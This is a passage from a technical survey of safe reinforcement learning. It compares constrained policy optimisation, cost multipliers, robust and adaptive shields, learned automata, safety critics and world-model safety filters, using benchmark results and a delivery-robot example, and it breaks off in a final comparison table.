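The practical version of CPO also simplifies the update. According to *TRC*, it replaces the reward and the constraint with linear approximations and the KL term with a quadratic one. It must also estimate the advantages from limited data. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), CPO guarantees that the policy stays within the limit only with unlimited data, and in practice it tends to oscillate around the limit and exceed it by a wide margin. This happens partly because the estimated cost advantages are noisy and partly because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

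Noise can make the robot underestimate its risk of falling. At a true risk of 5%, it falls three or fewer times in 100 runs about a quarter of the time, which puts its estimated risk below the limit. With δ = 0.02, one update can then raise its share of fast walks from 44% to 54%, which increases the true risk to 5.9%.

### A budget the agent can see

A third approach adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. The budget equals the cost limit at the start of a run, and each cost reduces it. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a penalty. The agent can therefore learn to be careful when little budget remains, such as after it has used 24 of its 25 points. Unlike the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which tracks a similar allowance, this approach does not block actions that would exceed the budget.

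The goal is for practically every run to stay within the limit, which is stricter than keeping the average within it. In principle, an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit would achieve this. Any policy that might exceed it would be infinitely bad, so the best policy would never do so, provided that some policy can always stay within the limit. In practice, the penalty is finite, and the learner may not find the best policy.

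In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind called PPOSauté. In one task, a small robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards with a cost limit of 25. With a penalty of 1, the average cost was about 94. Raising the penalty to 20 reduced the average cost to 12, but the reward fell from 35 to −11, so the robot met the limit without learning to reach the goals.

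### Results at the end of training

CRAX is a set of eight simulated tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. For example, a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit, and a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps per run, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They called a policy safe if its average undiscounted cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

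The table covers the 24 combinations of task and level. The last column shows how often each method produced the safe policy with the highest reward.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest average cost | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,245 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed price of 1 | 12 | 418 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Plain multiplier | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
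| PPOSauté | Visible budget | 6 | 481 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a multiplier | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |

A fixed penalty works poorly because the right penalty differs from task to task. Methods that adjust the penalty to meet the limit did much better, and when they exceeded the limit, it was usually by a small amount. PPOPID was never more than 1.5 points over. The plain multiplier exceeded the limit in only one case, by 0.3 points.

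Some of these safe policies achieve very little. At the hardest level, the six-legged robot has to keep four feet off the ground, and the plain multiplier produced a policy with an average cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. At the hardest level of the task with goals and hazards, the plain multiplier and P3O were both safe, but the plain multiplier scored 7 points and P3O scored 56.

The ranking by reward also depends on tuning. In a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS, and hardly changed the costs.

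### Overshoot during training

A method can end training within the limit after exceeding it for much of the time. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. In the humanoid speed task, all four finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. However, FOCOPS barely learned to run, earning 228 points compared with 2,443 for PPOLag. P3O exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 points over all of training, which is more than the limit itself.

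P3O learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, but it overshot the most on seven of them. On every task where PPOPID or PPOLag overshot, PPOPID overshot less, so the faster controller seems to help. In two navigation tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe, which is the same kind of exposure that Castellano and colleagues bounded for simpler problems.

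Zhang and colleagues report how often individual training episodes exceeded a limit of 25. They ran PPO with each type of multiplier on simulated cars, racecars and four-legged "ants", using five seeds per task.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Racecar reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racecar pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |
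| Car driving in circles | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Ant walking in circles | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Ant reaching goals | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

A policy whose average cost is exactly 25 could exceed 25 in about half of its episodes, so the average costs show more clearly than these percentages that the agents broke the limit. For the car pressing buttons, the average cost over training was 84 with the plain multiplier, 69 with PID and 34 with ADRC, all above the limit of 25.

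ADRC did best in all six rows, while PID did worse than the plain multiplier in two. But the task and the underlying learning algorithm mattered more than the controller. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PPO with TD3 or DDPG in the button task, about 99% or more of episodes exceeded the limit with every controller.

Some of their other figures are less reliable. For two of the car tasks, the same numbers appear under different task names in different tables, sometimes with the plain and PID versions swapped.

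Fewer constraint violations can also mean lower reward. On a simulated hopping robot, ADRC combined with a trust-region learner exceeded the limit in 1% of episodes, compared with 39% for PID, but earned a quarter less reward.

### Industrial planning problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on problems such as scheduling power plants, managing inventories and maintaining compressors. It compared each algorithm's results at the end of training with its results in ten test episodes, and flagged differences of more than 100 points and 30%.

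They found differences of more than 100 between the cost at the end of training and the test cost. On compressor maintenance, P3O and FOCOPS had test costs of 752 and 616 against a limit of 25. SACLag, a Lagrangian method, had a test cost of 153 on power plant scheduling. The difference was in the agent's favour on the inventory problem, where P3O's test cost was zero, so its cost at the end of training must have been above 100.

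Ramanujam and colleagues suggest several causes. Some algorithms reuse data from older policies, which can distort their estimates of the current policy's cost. Penalties may also adjust too late in problems where a small change to an action makes a plan infeasible.

On four of the problems, none of the eight algorithms met the limit. The lowest test cost was 180 for blending raw materials, 71 for each of the two problems in scheduling chemical production, and about 11,700 for running an air separation plant. An optimisation program that has the full model, as the designers did, can find the best plan for such problems without breaking any constraint, but the algorithms had to work from rewards and costs.

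### The case for learning constraints

Learned constraints are most attractive for systems too complex to analyse in advance. The CRAX humanoid observes 376 numbers and controls 17 motors, far too many for the exact safe-set method, which handles at most four state variables. In the humanoid speed task, the plain multiplier reduced the average cost from 1,153 to 12 and kept 45% of the unconstrained reward. The designer had to supply a speed limit and a cost signal, but not a list of safe states or a backup controller.

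A humanoid can also fall in a simulator without damaging a machine or losing much time. At 0.015 seconds per step, a real humanoid would need 87 days without a break to take 500 million steps. CRAX can simulate up to 340,000 of these steps per second, and at that rate the whole run takes about 25 minutes.

Camera images are still a problem, even though the methods accept them as input. Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and three of the safe methods on 64 × 64 pixel images. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including ordinary PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, every method got less reward than it did with numerical sensor data, and the safe methods had more trouble staying within the limit.

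A simulator is a form of prior knowledge. Learned constraint methods only need it to generate experience, so it can be far more complicated than the model behind a shield. But if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot that stays within its limit in the simulator may exceed it in the warehouse. Without a better simulator, the robot would have to learn the difference from real falls in the warehouse.

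## Can the missing model be learned well enough to build a shield?

A designer without a model could also let the robot collect data first, use its falls to estimate the probabilities that a shield needs, and then compute the shield. The simplest method is to count the falls. If the robot falls on 12 of 100 fast walks, the estimated risk is 12%, and the program treats that figure as exact.

Such a *point estimate* can be badly wrong when data are scarce. If the true risk of a fall is 10%, the robot still completes ten fast walks without falling 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The estimated risk is then zero, and a shield with a 5% limit lets the robot walk fast on every run. In a warehouse with 20 such ledges, each tried ten times, about seven would have an estimated risk of zero. The shield would allow fast walking on those seven and block it on the rest, so overestimates on some ledges would not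 offset the underestimates on others.

A more careful program uses an upper confidence bound, the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the data. After *n* walks without a fall, the one-sided 95% bound is the risk *p* at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no falls in *n* walks, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten walks, *p* is 26%, so the program still blocks the fast walk.

### How many walks does it take?

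To show with 95% confidence that the slow walk's risk is below 5%, the robot needs 59 walks without a fall, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the true risk is 1%, the robot will complete 59 walks without a fall only 55% of the time. A test that allows one fall needs at least 93 walks. The designer has to choose the sample size beforehand, since extending the test after each fall lowers the confidence below 95%.

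The choice of formula can matter even more. Hoeffding's inequality is common because it is simple and works for any bounded quantity. After *n* walks, it places the true risk within √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) of the observed rate with 95% confidence. If the robot falls on 1% of its walks, this margin must shrink to 4 percentage points, which takes about 1,150 walks and 12 expected falls. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count, needs only 110 walks with one fall. Hoeffding's inequality needs more because its margin is the same for a risk of 1% as for a risk of 50%, although counts of rare events vary much less.

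A real shield needs many probabilities at once. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has up to 253,125 possible transitions, and to be 95% sure that every interval is correct, the designer must divide the 5% chance of error among them. Showing that an event has a risk below 5% takes 72 event-free trials with a single two-sided 95% interval and 315 with the stricter one, a little over four times as many. The larger problem is that the agent has to try all five actions in all 225 cells. At 315 trials each, that makes about 354,000 trials, including many of the most dangerous actions.

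### Planning for the worst probabilities

The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which gives the agent a risk allowance for the whole run, requires exact probabilities. Their *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval. This gives a *robust MDP*, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given sets.

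The program then computes a worst-case risk β for every state. It sets β to 1 wherever the agent has already broken the specification, and elsewhere looks for values that satisfy

β(*s*) = minₐ max_μ Σ μ(*s′*) β(*s′*).

The agent picks the action *a*, and an imaginary opponent picks μ, the worst probabilities that fit the intervals. With no data, the opponent can choose any next state, as in the game behind a classical shield. As data accumulate, the opponent's options narrow until only the true probabilities remain.

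Like the 2025 shield, this shield tracks the remaining risk allowance, or *violation budget*, while the agent runs, but it uses worst-case probabilities instead of exact ones.

The table applies this to the delivery robot with its 5% limit. It assumes that the robot tries both speeds equally often, that it falls at exactly the true rates (rounded to whole falls), and that the designer already knows the detour carries no risk. Both upper bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

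| Walks at each speed | Falls during data collection | Upper bound, slow | Upper bound, fast | Best behaviour allowed | True chance of a fall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 31% | 45% | Slow walk on 16% of runs, otherwise detour | 0.2% | 5.47 |
| 100 | 11 | 5.4% | 18% | Slow walk on 92% of runs, otherwise detour | 0.9% | 7.68 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 1.8% | 12% | Slow walk on 69% of runs, fast on 31% | 3.8% | 8.26 |
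| 10,000 | 1,100 | 1.2% | 10.6% | Slow walk on 60% of runs, fast on 40% | 4.6% | 8.36 |
| Exact probabilities known | 0 | 1% | 10% | Slow walk on 56% of runs, fast on 44% | 5% | 8.40 |

The first 100 walks at each speed provide enough data to recover most of the points a worst-case shield gives up. Increasing the number of walks from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.10 points per run and leads to 990 more falls. Those extra walks make sense in a simulator, but hardly in a warehouse.

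Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. They also prove that the shield permits almost every policy that is safe in the worst case, so the remaining caution comes from the data rather than the shield's design.

### What data cannot rule out

In the table, the designer had to supply the fact that the detour carries no risk, because no number of safe trips can prove it. After a million detours without a fall, the upper bound on the risk of falling is still about 4 in a million per trip. That hardly matters for one trip, but if an agent works indefinitely, its worst-case risk of eventually falling is 1, and no robust shield exists.

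Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the designer two ways around this. The designer can supply either the transition graph, which lists the next states that each action can lead to, or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, 368 detours without a fall are enough to rule out falls there. If it is 0.1%, it takes 3,688.

If the designer sets the minimum probability too high, the shield can miss a real danger. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not occur in 368 trials about 96% of the time, and the program would then treat it as impossible.

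### Robust shields in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on six simulated tasks: two versions each of a media player that manages a buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, and compared the robust shields with one that used the true probabilities and one that used point estimates.

The robust shields met the required level of safety whenever there were enough data to build them. The shield built from point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, despite earning high rewards in tasks such as Pacman. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities. In a version of Pacman where the player sometimes slips, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy met the limit.

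These tests are too small to confirm the safety levels. Four of the six tasks allowed violations on half of all runs, and each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 6.4%, which is not enough to confirm the 5% limit in ordinary Pacman. The main evidence for the robust shields is therefore the proof, but the tests do show that point estimates fail in practice.

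The method needs data only about what matters for safety. The Pacman map allows up to 268 million arrangements of coins, but the coins have no effect on whether the ghost catches Pacman. Without them, the model has 4,624 states.

In these experiments, the samples came from a simulator. Confidence intervals account for random sampling error but not for errors in the simulator, so if the simulator is wrong, more samples only narrow the interval around an incorrect risk estimate.

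### Learning the probabilities while acting

Without a simulator or old records, the agent has to collect data in the real environment, where accidents have real consequences. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns its task while a program learns the shield. The designer supplies the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. The agent records every transition, and the program updates its intervals for the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

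The shield is probabilistic, with a 5% threshold and a 100-step lookahead, and is computed from the worst probabilities within the intervals. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

This caution can prevent the shield from ever improving. Before the robot has tried the slow walk, the walk's risk could be anything up to 100%, so the shield blocks it, just as it would block an action already shown to be dangerous. The robot then never gathers the data that would show the risk is only 1%.

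One solution is to use the lower end of each interval instead. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, this optimistic shield allows it, while the cautious one blocks it. Brorholt and colleagues keep the cautious shield by default, but at each step the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones.

This random choice makes the delivery robot fall on about one run in 545. After 6,000 runs, the robot has walked the ledge about 100 times at each speed and fallen 11 times, which is well within the owner's 5% limit. But an agent that makes 100 decisions per run makes five random, unshielded choices on an average run, so this way of learning is unsafe if a single wrong action can be fatal.

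Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. When they restricted random exploration to the actions the shield allowed, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had accepted one route, and in two environments it missed better routes.

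A cautious shield can make the final policy less safe. In one task, an aircraft has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along that route. Other routes might have been safer, but their intervals stayed wide, so the shield kept the agent on the first route.

The guarantee also depends on how the program computes the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues' default method converges to the true probabilities with unlimited data but guarantees nothing after a finite number of trials. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for the model with finite data, but it needs more data than the default and in some cases never became precise enough. Neither version protects the agent while it ignores the shield.

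### When the danger lies beyond the lookahead

Learning the probabilities does not help if the shield looks too few steps ahead. In Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads environment, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In their gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The table shows how often the final policies ended in an unsafe state.

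| Lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads environment, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead did no better than one that looked 6 steps ahead. The designer had to know that the relevant danger could be 100 steps away. Simply choosing a very long lookahead has its own drawback. In the gravity environment, increasing it from 100 to 200 steps prevented a few more crashes but took away most of the remaining reward.

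### Learning the structure as well

The methods so far start with a list of states. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* learns the states too, by building an automaton from the agent's records. A program arranges all recorded sequences of actions and outcomes in a tree. It then merges two points in the tree if the records after them match for enough steps.

Merging lets the shield block an action in a place where the agent hasn't tried it yet. If the robot has fallen while walking fast on one ledge, and a second ledge has behaved the same way so far, the shield can block the fast walk on both. This is a mistake if the second ledge is twice as wide. If the program merges too readily, the shield blocks safe actions and the agent learns less.

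The method treats untried actions as safe unless merging suggests otherwise. The agent can therefore keep exploring, but it can still have an accident the first time it meets a new kind of danger. The shield guarantees safety only once the automaton covers everything the system can do. The method also assumes that the same action and the same observable event together always produce the same result, so if gusts of wind can topple the robot, its records must include them.

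In tests on seven benchmarks, dynamic shielding produced fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either ordinary learning or an earlier safety method. In a car-racing game, it reduced these episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. It helped much less on a small grid that the agent shared with a randomly moving robot, where the number fell from 6,996 to 5,623. On that grid, the final controller was safe in 73% of test episodes when trained with the shield and 80% when trained without one, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration.

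*Automata Learning meets Shielding* covers environments where an action can have random results. Its program merges two states when a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happens after them, then estimates probabilities for the merged model. The first shield allows every action. During training, the program treats actions with unknown effects as harmless, but in the final shield it treats them as breaking the rule.

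In these tests, agents crossed slippery grids with pits. Agents with learned shields earned higher rewards on the larger grids of two of the three types, but the shields made hardly any difference on the third. In one set of grids, the agent consistently fell into pits early in training, before the program had learned a useful shield. On the largest grid in that set, the number of falls at the end of training still varied widely between repetitions.

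This method needs no transition graph, but the designer still has to decide what the program observes. In the tests, each observation included the type of terrain and whether there was a pit in any of the four neighbouring cells. The program was therefore given the locations of nearby pits and only had to learn how the agent moves and slips.

### Smoothness and a safe start

When positions and speeds vary continuously, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't count how often each outcome occurs there. Gaussian-process methods, like the rover's algorithm described earlier, instead predict from nearby measurements. A Gaussian process gives every point a prediction and an uncertainty, which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them.

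Suppose the delivery robot can walk at any speed. The designer knows that the risk of a fall is at most 1% at 0.2 metres per second, and that it rises by at most 1 percentage point for each additional 0.1 metres per second. Under a 5% limit, the robot can then safely try any speed up to 0.6 metres per second. If tests at 0.6 show a risk of at most 2%, it can go up to 0.9. But the guarantee fails if the risk rises faster than assumed, for example because the robot starts to hop at 0.7.

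*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole policies. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and allows a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit under all of them. It first runs the allowed policies that lead to the states where its predictions are most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify, and the algorithm eventually switches to maximising reward.

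A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including during learning. It assumes that the designer can supply at least one safe policy, the cost function, the form of the noise, and bounds on how sharply the dynamics can vary.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm learned for ten episodes without a safety violation. A version that planned with only the average prediction was unsafe, though it eventually earned more reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. The networks first needed 200,000 steps of data collected without any penalty for unsafe behaviour.

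*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) also considers how the system returns to its starting region after each trial. The method starts from one control known to be safe and one known to end where a reset is possible. It estimates the probabilities of staying safe and of being able to reset, and tests a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both are high enough. The designer must also supply a limit on how sharply these probabilities can vary.

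In tests on a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions, strict safety requirements limited what the method could learn. When the required probabilities were 90%, the mean squared error of its safety predictions was 0.70, compared with 0.002 without requirements. Much of this error is probably excess caution, because the estimator predicts a safety probability near zero for controls far from its data.

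Exploration slows near the limit because each step requires a more precise estimate. If the robot's risk is at most 4.5% at its current speed, it can increase its speed by only 0.05 metres per second, and it needs many trials to establish even that. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that exploration may stop completely at such a bottleneck, even if safe controls lie beyond it.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues apply their safety requirement to each moment separately, so a vehicle that meets a 90% requirement may still leave the safe region on more than 10% of runs. They leave abrupt changes to future work, including those that occur when vehicles and pedestrians interact.

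### What the designer still has to supply

All of these methods replace part of the model with data, but each still depends on some prior knowledge.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Source of data | Treatment of untried actions | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Specification, safety-relevant states, and a transition graph or minimum probability | Simulator or earlier records | Assumes the worst | Probabilistic, with high confidence, once the shield exists |
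| Adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues | Safe states, transition graph and a sufficient lookahead | The agent's own runs | Assumes the worst by default, but random exploration ignores the shield | No guarantee during training |
| *Dynamic Shielding* | Specification and observations that reveal every random influence | The agent's own runs | Allows them unless similar cases went badly | Hard, but only once the automaton covers the whole system |
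| *Automata Learning meets Shielding* | Specification and a choice of safety-relevant observations | The agent's own runs | Allows them in training and blocks them afterwards | Fewer violations in some tests, no guarantee during training |
| ActSafe with Gaussian processes, As and colleagues | Cost function and limit, smoothness, form of the noise, and a safe starting policy | The agent's own runs | Allows a policy only if all plausible models keep it within the limit | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
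| Safe learning of stochastic dynamics, Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Safe region, smoothness, and safe and resettable starting controls | The agent's own runs | Allows a control only if the lower bounds on safety and reset are high enough | Required probability of safety at each moment, with high confidence |

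## Can an agent learn to judge danger directly?

An agent can also learn to estimate the chance that each action will end in an accident, without using a model of its environment. The learned function that makes this estimate, called a safety critic, can work from camera images and needs no list of states. But it is usually a neural network fitted to past experience, and without a model of the environment, engineers can only check it against more experience.

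### From accidents to a danger score

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such a critic with a recursive equation. Let *c*(*s*) be 1 if state *s* is a violation and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a violation ends the run. The critic *Q* should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*) + (1 − *c*(*s*)) γ E[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over both, and γ is a discount factor. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts *Q* to bring the two sides closer together on recorded steps. With γ = 0.8, the last action before a certain fall scores 0.8, the one before it 0.64, and the one before that 0.51.

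Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic as a filter, masking every action whose score exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds it, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

With γ = 1, the score is the probability of a violation. With a smaller γ, more distant violations score lower, so the threshold also limits how far ahead the filter can detect them. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3 for one simulated navigation task. An inevitable crash five steps away then scores 0.33, so the filter intervenes, but one six steps away scores 0.26, so the filter allows the action. A larger γ gives earlier warning, but the paper found that too large a value spread high scores across the whole map, which made safe and unsafe places hard to tell apart.

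The score also depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the delivery robot used to step onto the ledge and then walk fast, its records make stepping onto the ledge look dangerous, even if it now walks slowly. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this error by training the critic on the behaviour of policies that the critic already filters.

The critic was trained on an easier task where failures were acceptable, then used while the agent learned a harder one. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic.

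Their safety proof requires much more than these experiments provide. It assumes that the critic is exact wherever it has data, that the earlier data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state has a safe action. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The delivery robot's slow walk violates this last assumption, because its 1% risk is neither zero nor above 5%.

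### Recovery policies and conservative critics

Thananjeyan and colleagues use a second learned policy, the *recovery policy*, which takes over when the critic's score is too high and is trained to lower it. This lets the first policy focus on the task.

Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations. One test used a surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. For this initial training, the researchers steered the tip towards obstacles for 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained violations. Their comparison with other methods counts only the violations after this training. Leaving out the earlier ones makes sense for plastic obstacles that a robot can touch safely, but it would be misleading if each contact did damage.

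Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which component had failed in each violation. In a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed or took over too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had not detected the danger in any of those cases.

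Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train an agent to overestimate danger. Training raises the danger scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers those of actions already in the data, so an untried action that the policy favors starts with a high score. In five simulated tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods.

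Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate.

Later methods keep the same components but train them differently. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter modifies the task policy's actions, and a backup policy helps train the critic. The task reward contains no safety term, so the task policy adapts to danger only through the filter's corrections. The paper proves a result for an ideal filter but states that this result does not guarantee the learned filter is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses several critics and gives more weight to the most pessimistic ones. The method reduced serious failures when a simulated four-legged robot was pushed or the terrain changed. *Safe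 Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines recovery with a learned model of the dynamics.

An agent can also learn caution from expert demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) makes the agent pessimistic about states that do not resemble the demonstrations. This reduced constraint violations in four simulated tasks, but the agent also earned somewhat less reward. Where demonstrations are sparse, the method can still be too cautious or not cautious enough.

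### Which mistakes get corrected?

If a critic wrongly scores an action as dangerous, the agent avoids the action and doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the score, as with a cautious learned shield. If the critic wrongly scores an action as safe, the agent keeps taking it until there is an accident.

Suppose the delivery robot tries both speeds ten times on each of 100 similar ledges, and a simple critic counts the falls on each ledge separately. With a 5% threshold, one fall in ten walks blocks a speed. The slow walk, which has a true risk of 1%, produces at least one fall on about ten ledges, and the robot never walks slowly there again. The fast walk, which has a true risk of 10%, produces no falls on about 35 ledges. The robot keeps walking fast there until it falls, which takes another ten walks per ledge on average. Over time, falls correct the critic's underestimates of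 risk, but its overestimates remain.

A neural critic generalizes across similar ledges, so safe walks on one can correct the score on another, but a mistake about one can also spread to the others.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that many such mistakes do not change what the agent does. The paper considers a fixed controller and a constraint that replaces each action it blocks with the closest allowed one. In the earlier example, the agent wants to steer 7 degrees to one side, but only angles up to 4 degrees either way are safe, so its best safe choice is 4 degrees to that side. The constraint produces this choice as long as it allows 4 degrees and blocks every larger angle on that side, up to the maximum of 10. The agent would still steer 4 degrees if the constraint wrongly allowed 8 degrees to the other side or wrongly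 blocked driving straight on.

The angles above 4 form the *critical set*, the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's preferred action as the best safe action is. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint containing the best safe actions gives the right result if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. A controller that always picks the permitted action closest to its preferred one keeps choosing actions from this set until the constraint excludes them all, so it needs no separate exploration.

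The test used a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable and began with a cautious constraint. The vehicle failed four times in 20 episodes, the last in episode 15. The final constraint excluded 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2% of the action range.

This makes excessive caution less of a problem, but only when it blocks actions the controller does not need. The theorem assumes that the constraint already allows the best safe action. That assumption may be false on the ten ledges where the robot's critic blocks the slow walk, and the theorem provides no way to make it true. Mistakes that allow unsafe actions inside the critical set still lead to accidents, as the vehicle's four failures show.

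The critical set also changes with the policy. If the steering agent starts to prefer steering 7 degrees toward the other side, the constraint's harmless mistake at 8 degrees becomes dangerous. For a controller that picks actions at random, the critical set contains every unsafe action available from a state where safety is still possible. A reinforcement learner changes its policy throughout training, so it benefits less from the result than a fixed controller does. Massiani and colleagues leave open how these changes affect the number of samples needed.

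### Shields that imagine the future

A *world model* predicts what happens next, rather than reducing everything that might go wrong to one score, as a critic does. An encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, and a second network predicts how an action changes these numbers. Before the agent acts, a shield can use the model to simulate possible futures and block the action if too many of them end in a violation.

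*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* calls this latent shielding. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops it further, and *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) seeks probabilistic guarantees for it when states vary continuously.

Simulating more futures cannot correct errors in the model itself. If the model's training data included no ice, even a million simulated walks cannot show how risky it is to walk on ice.

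Another group of methods, latent safety filters, asks whether the agent could still avoid failure if it did its best from now on. A learned classifier gives each latent state *z* a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative for a failure. The filter's value function is

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z′*)},

where *z′* is the latent state the model predicts after action *a*. *V* is the worst margin on the best available path. If it is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter lets the task policy act only if *V* stays above a small threshold at the next state, and otherwise switches to a policy that maximises *V*.

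*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses latent states of 544 numbers in one task, far too many to compute *V* exactly. It therefore uses reinforcement learning to approximate *V* inside the world model. Errors can come from the encoder, the predicted dynamics, the failure classifier or the value function.

An encoder can also discard the information that safety depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must treat them alike. If a wet ledge and a dry one get the same encoding, the filter has to allow the robot onto both or neither. Designers can add safety labels to the world model's training or train a separate encoder on those labels, but both remedies need examples of the danger.

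### Low cost after training, high cost before it

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a method that combines a world model with a safe policy. At each step, the agent plans three steps ahead. It follows the plan only if the critics predict at least as much reward as for the safe policy's action, and no more safety cost.

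The table compares SPOWL with SafeDreamer, another safe method that uses a world model, and with TD-MPC2, which ignores cost. In each task, a simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The last column is the reported average cost per step multiplied by the 5 million training steps.

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost per episode after training | Total cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
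| Simple robot, easier level | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
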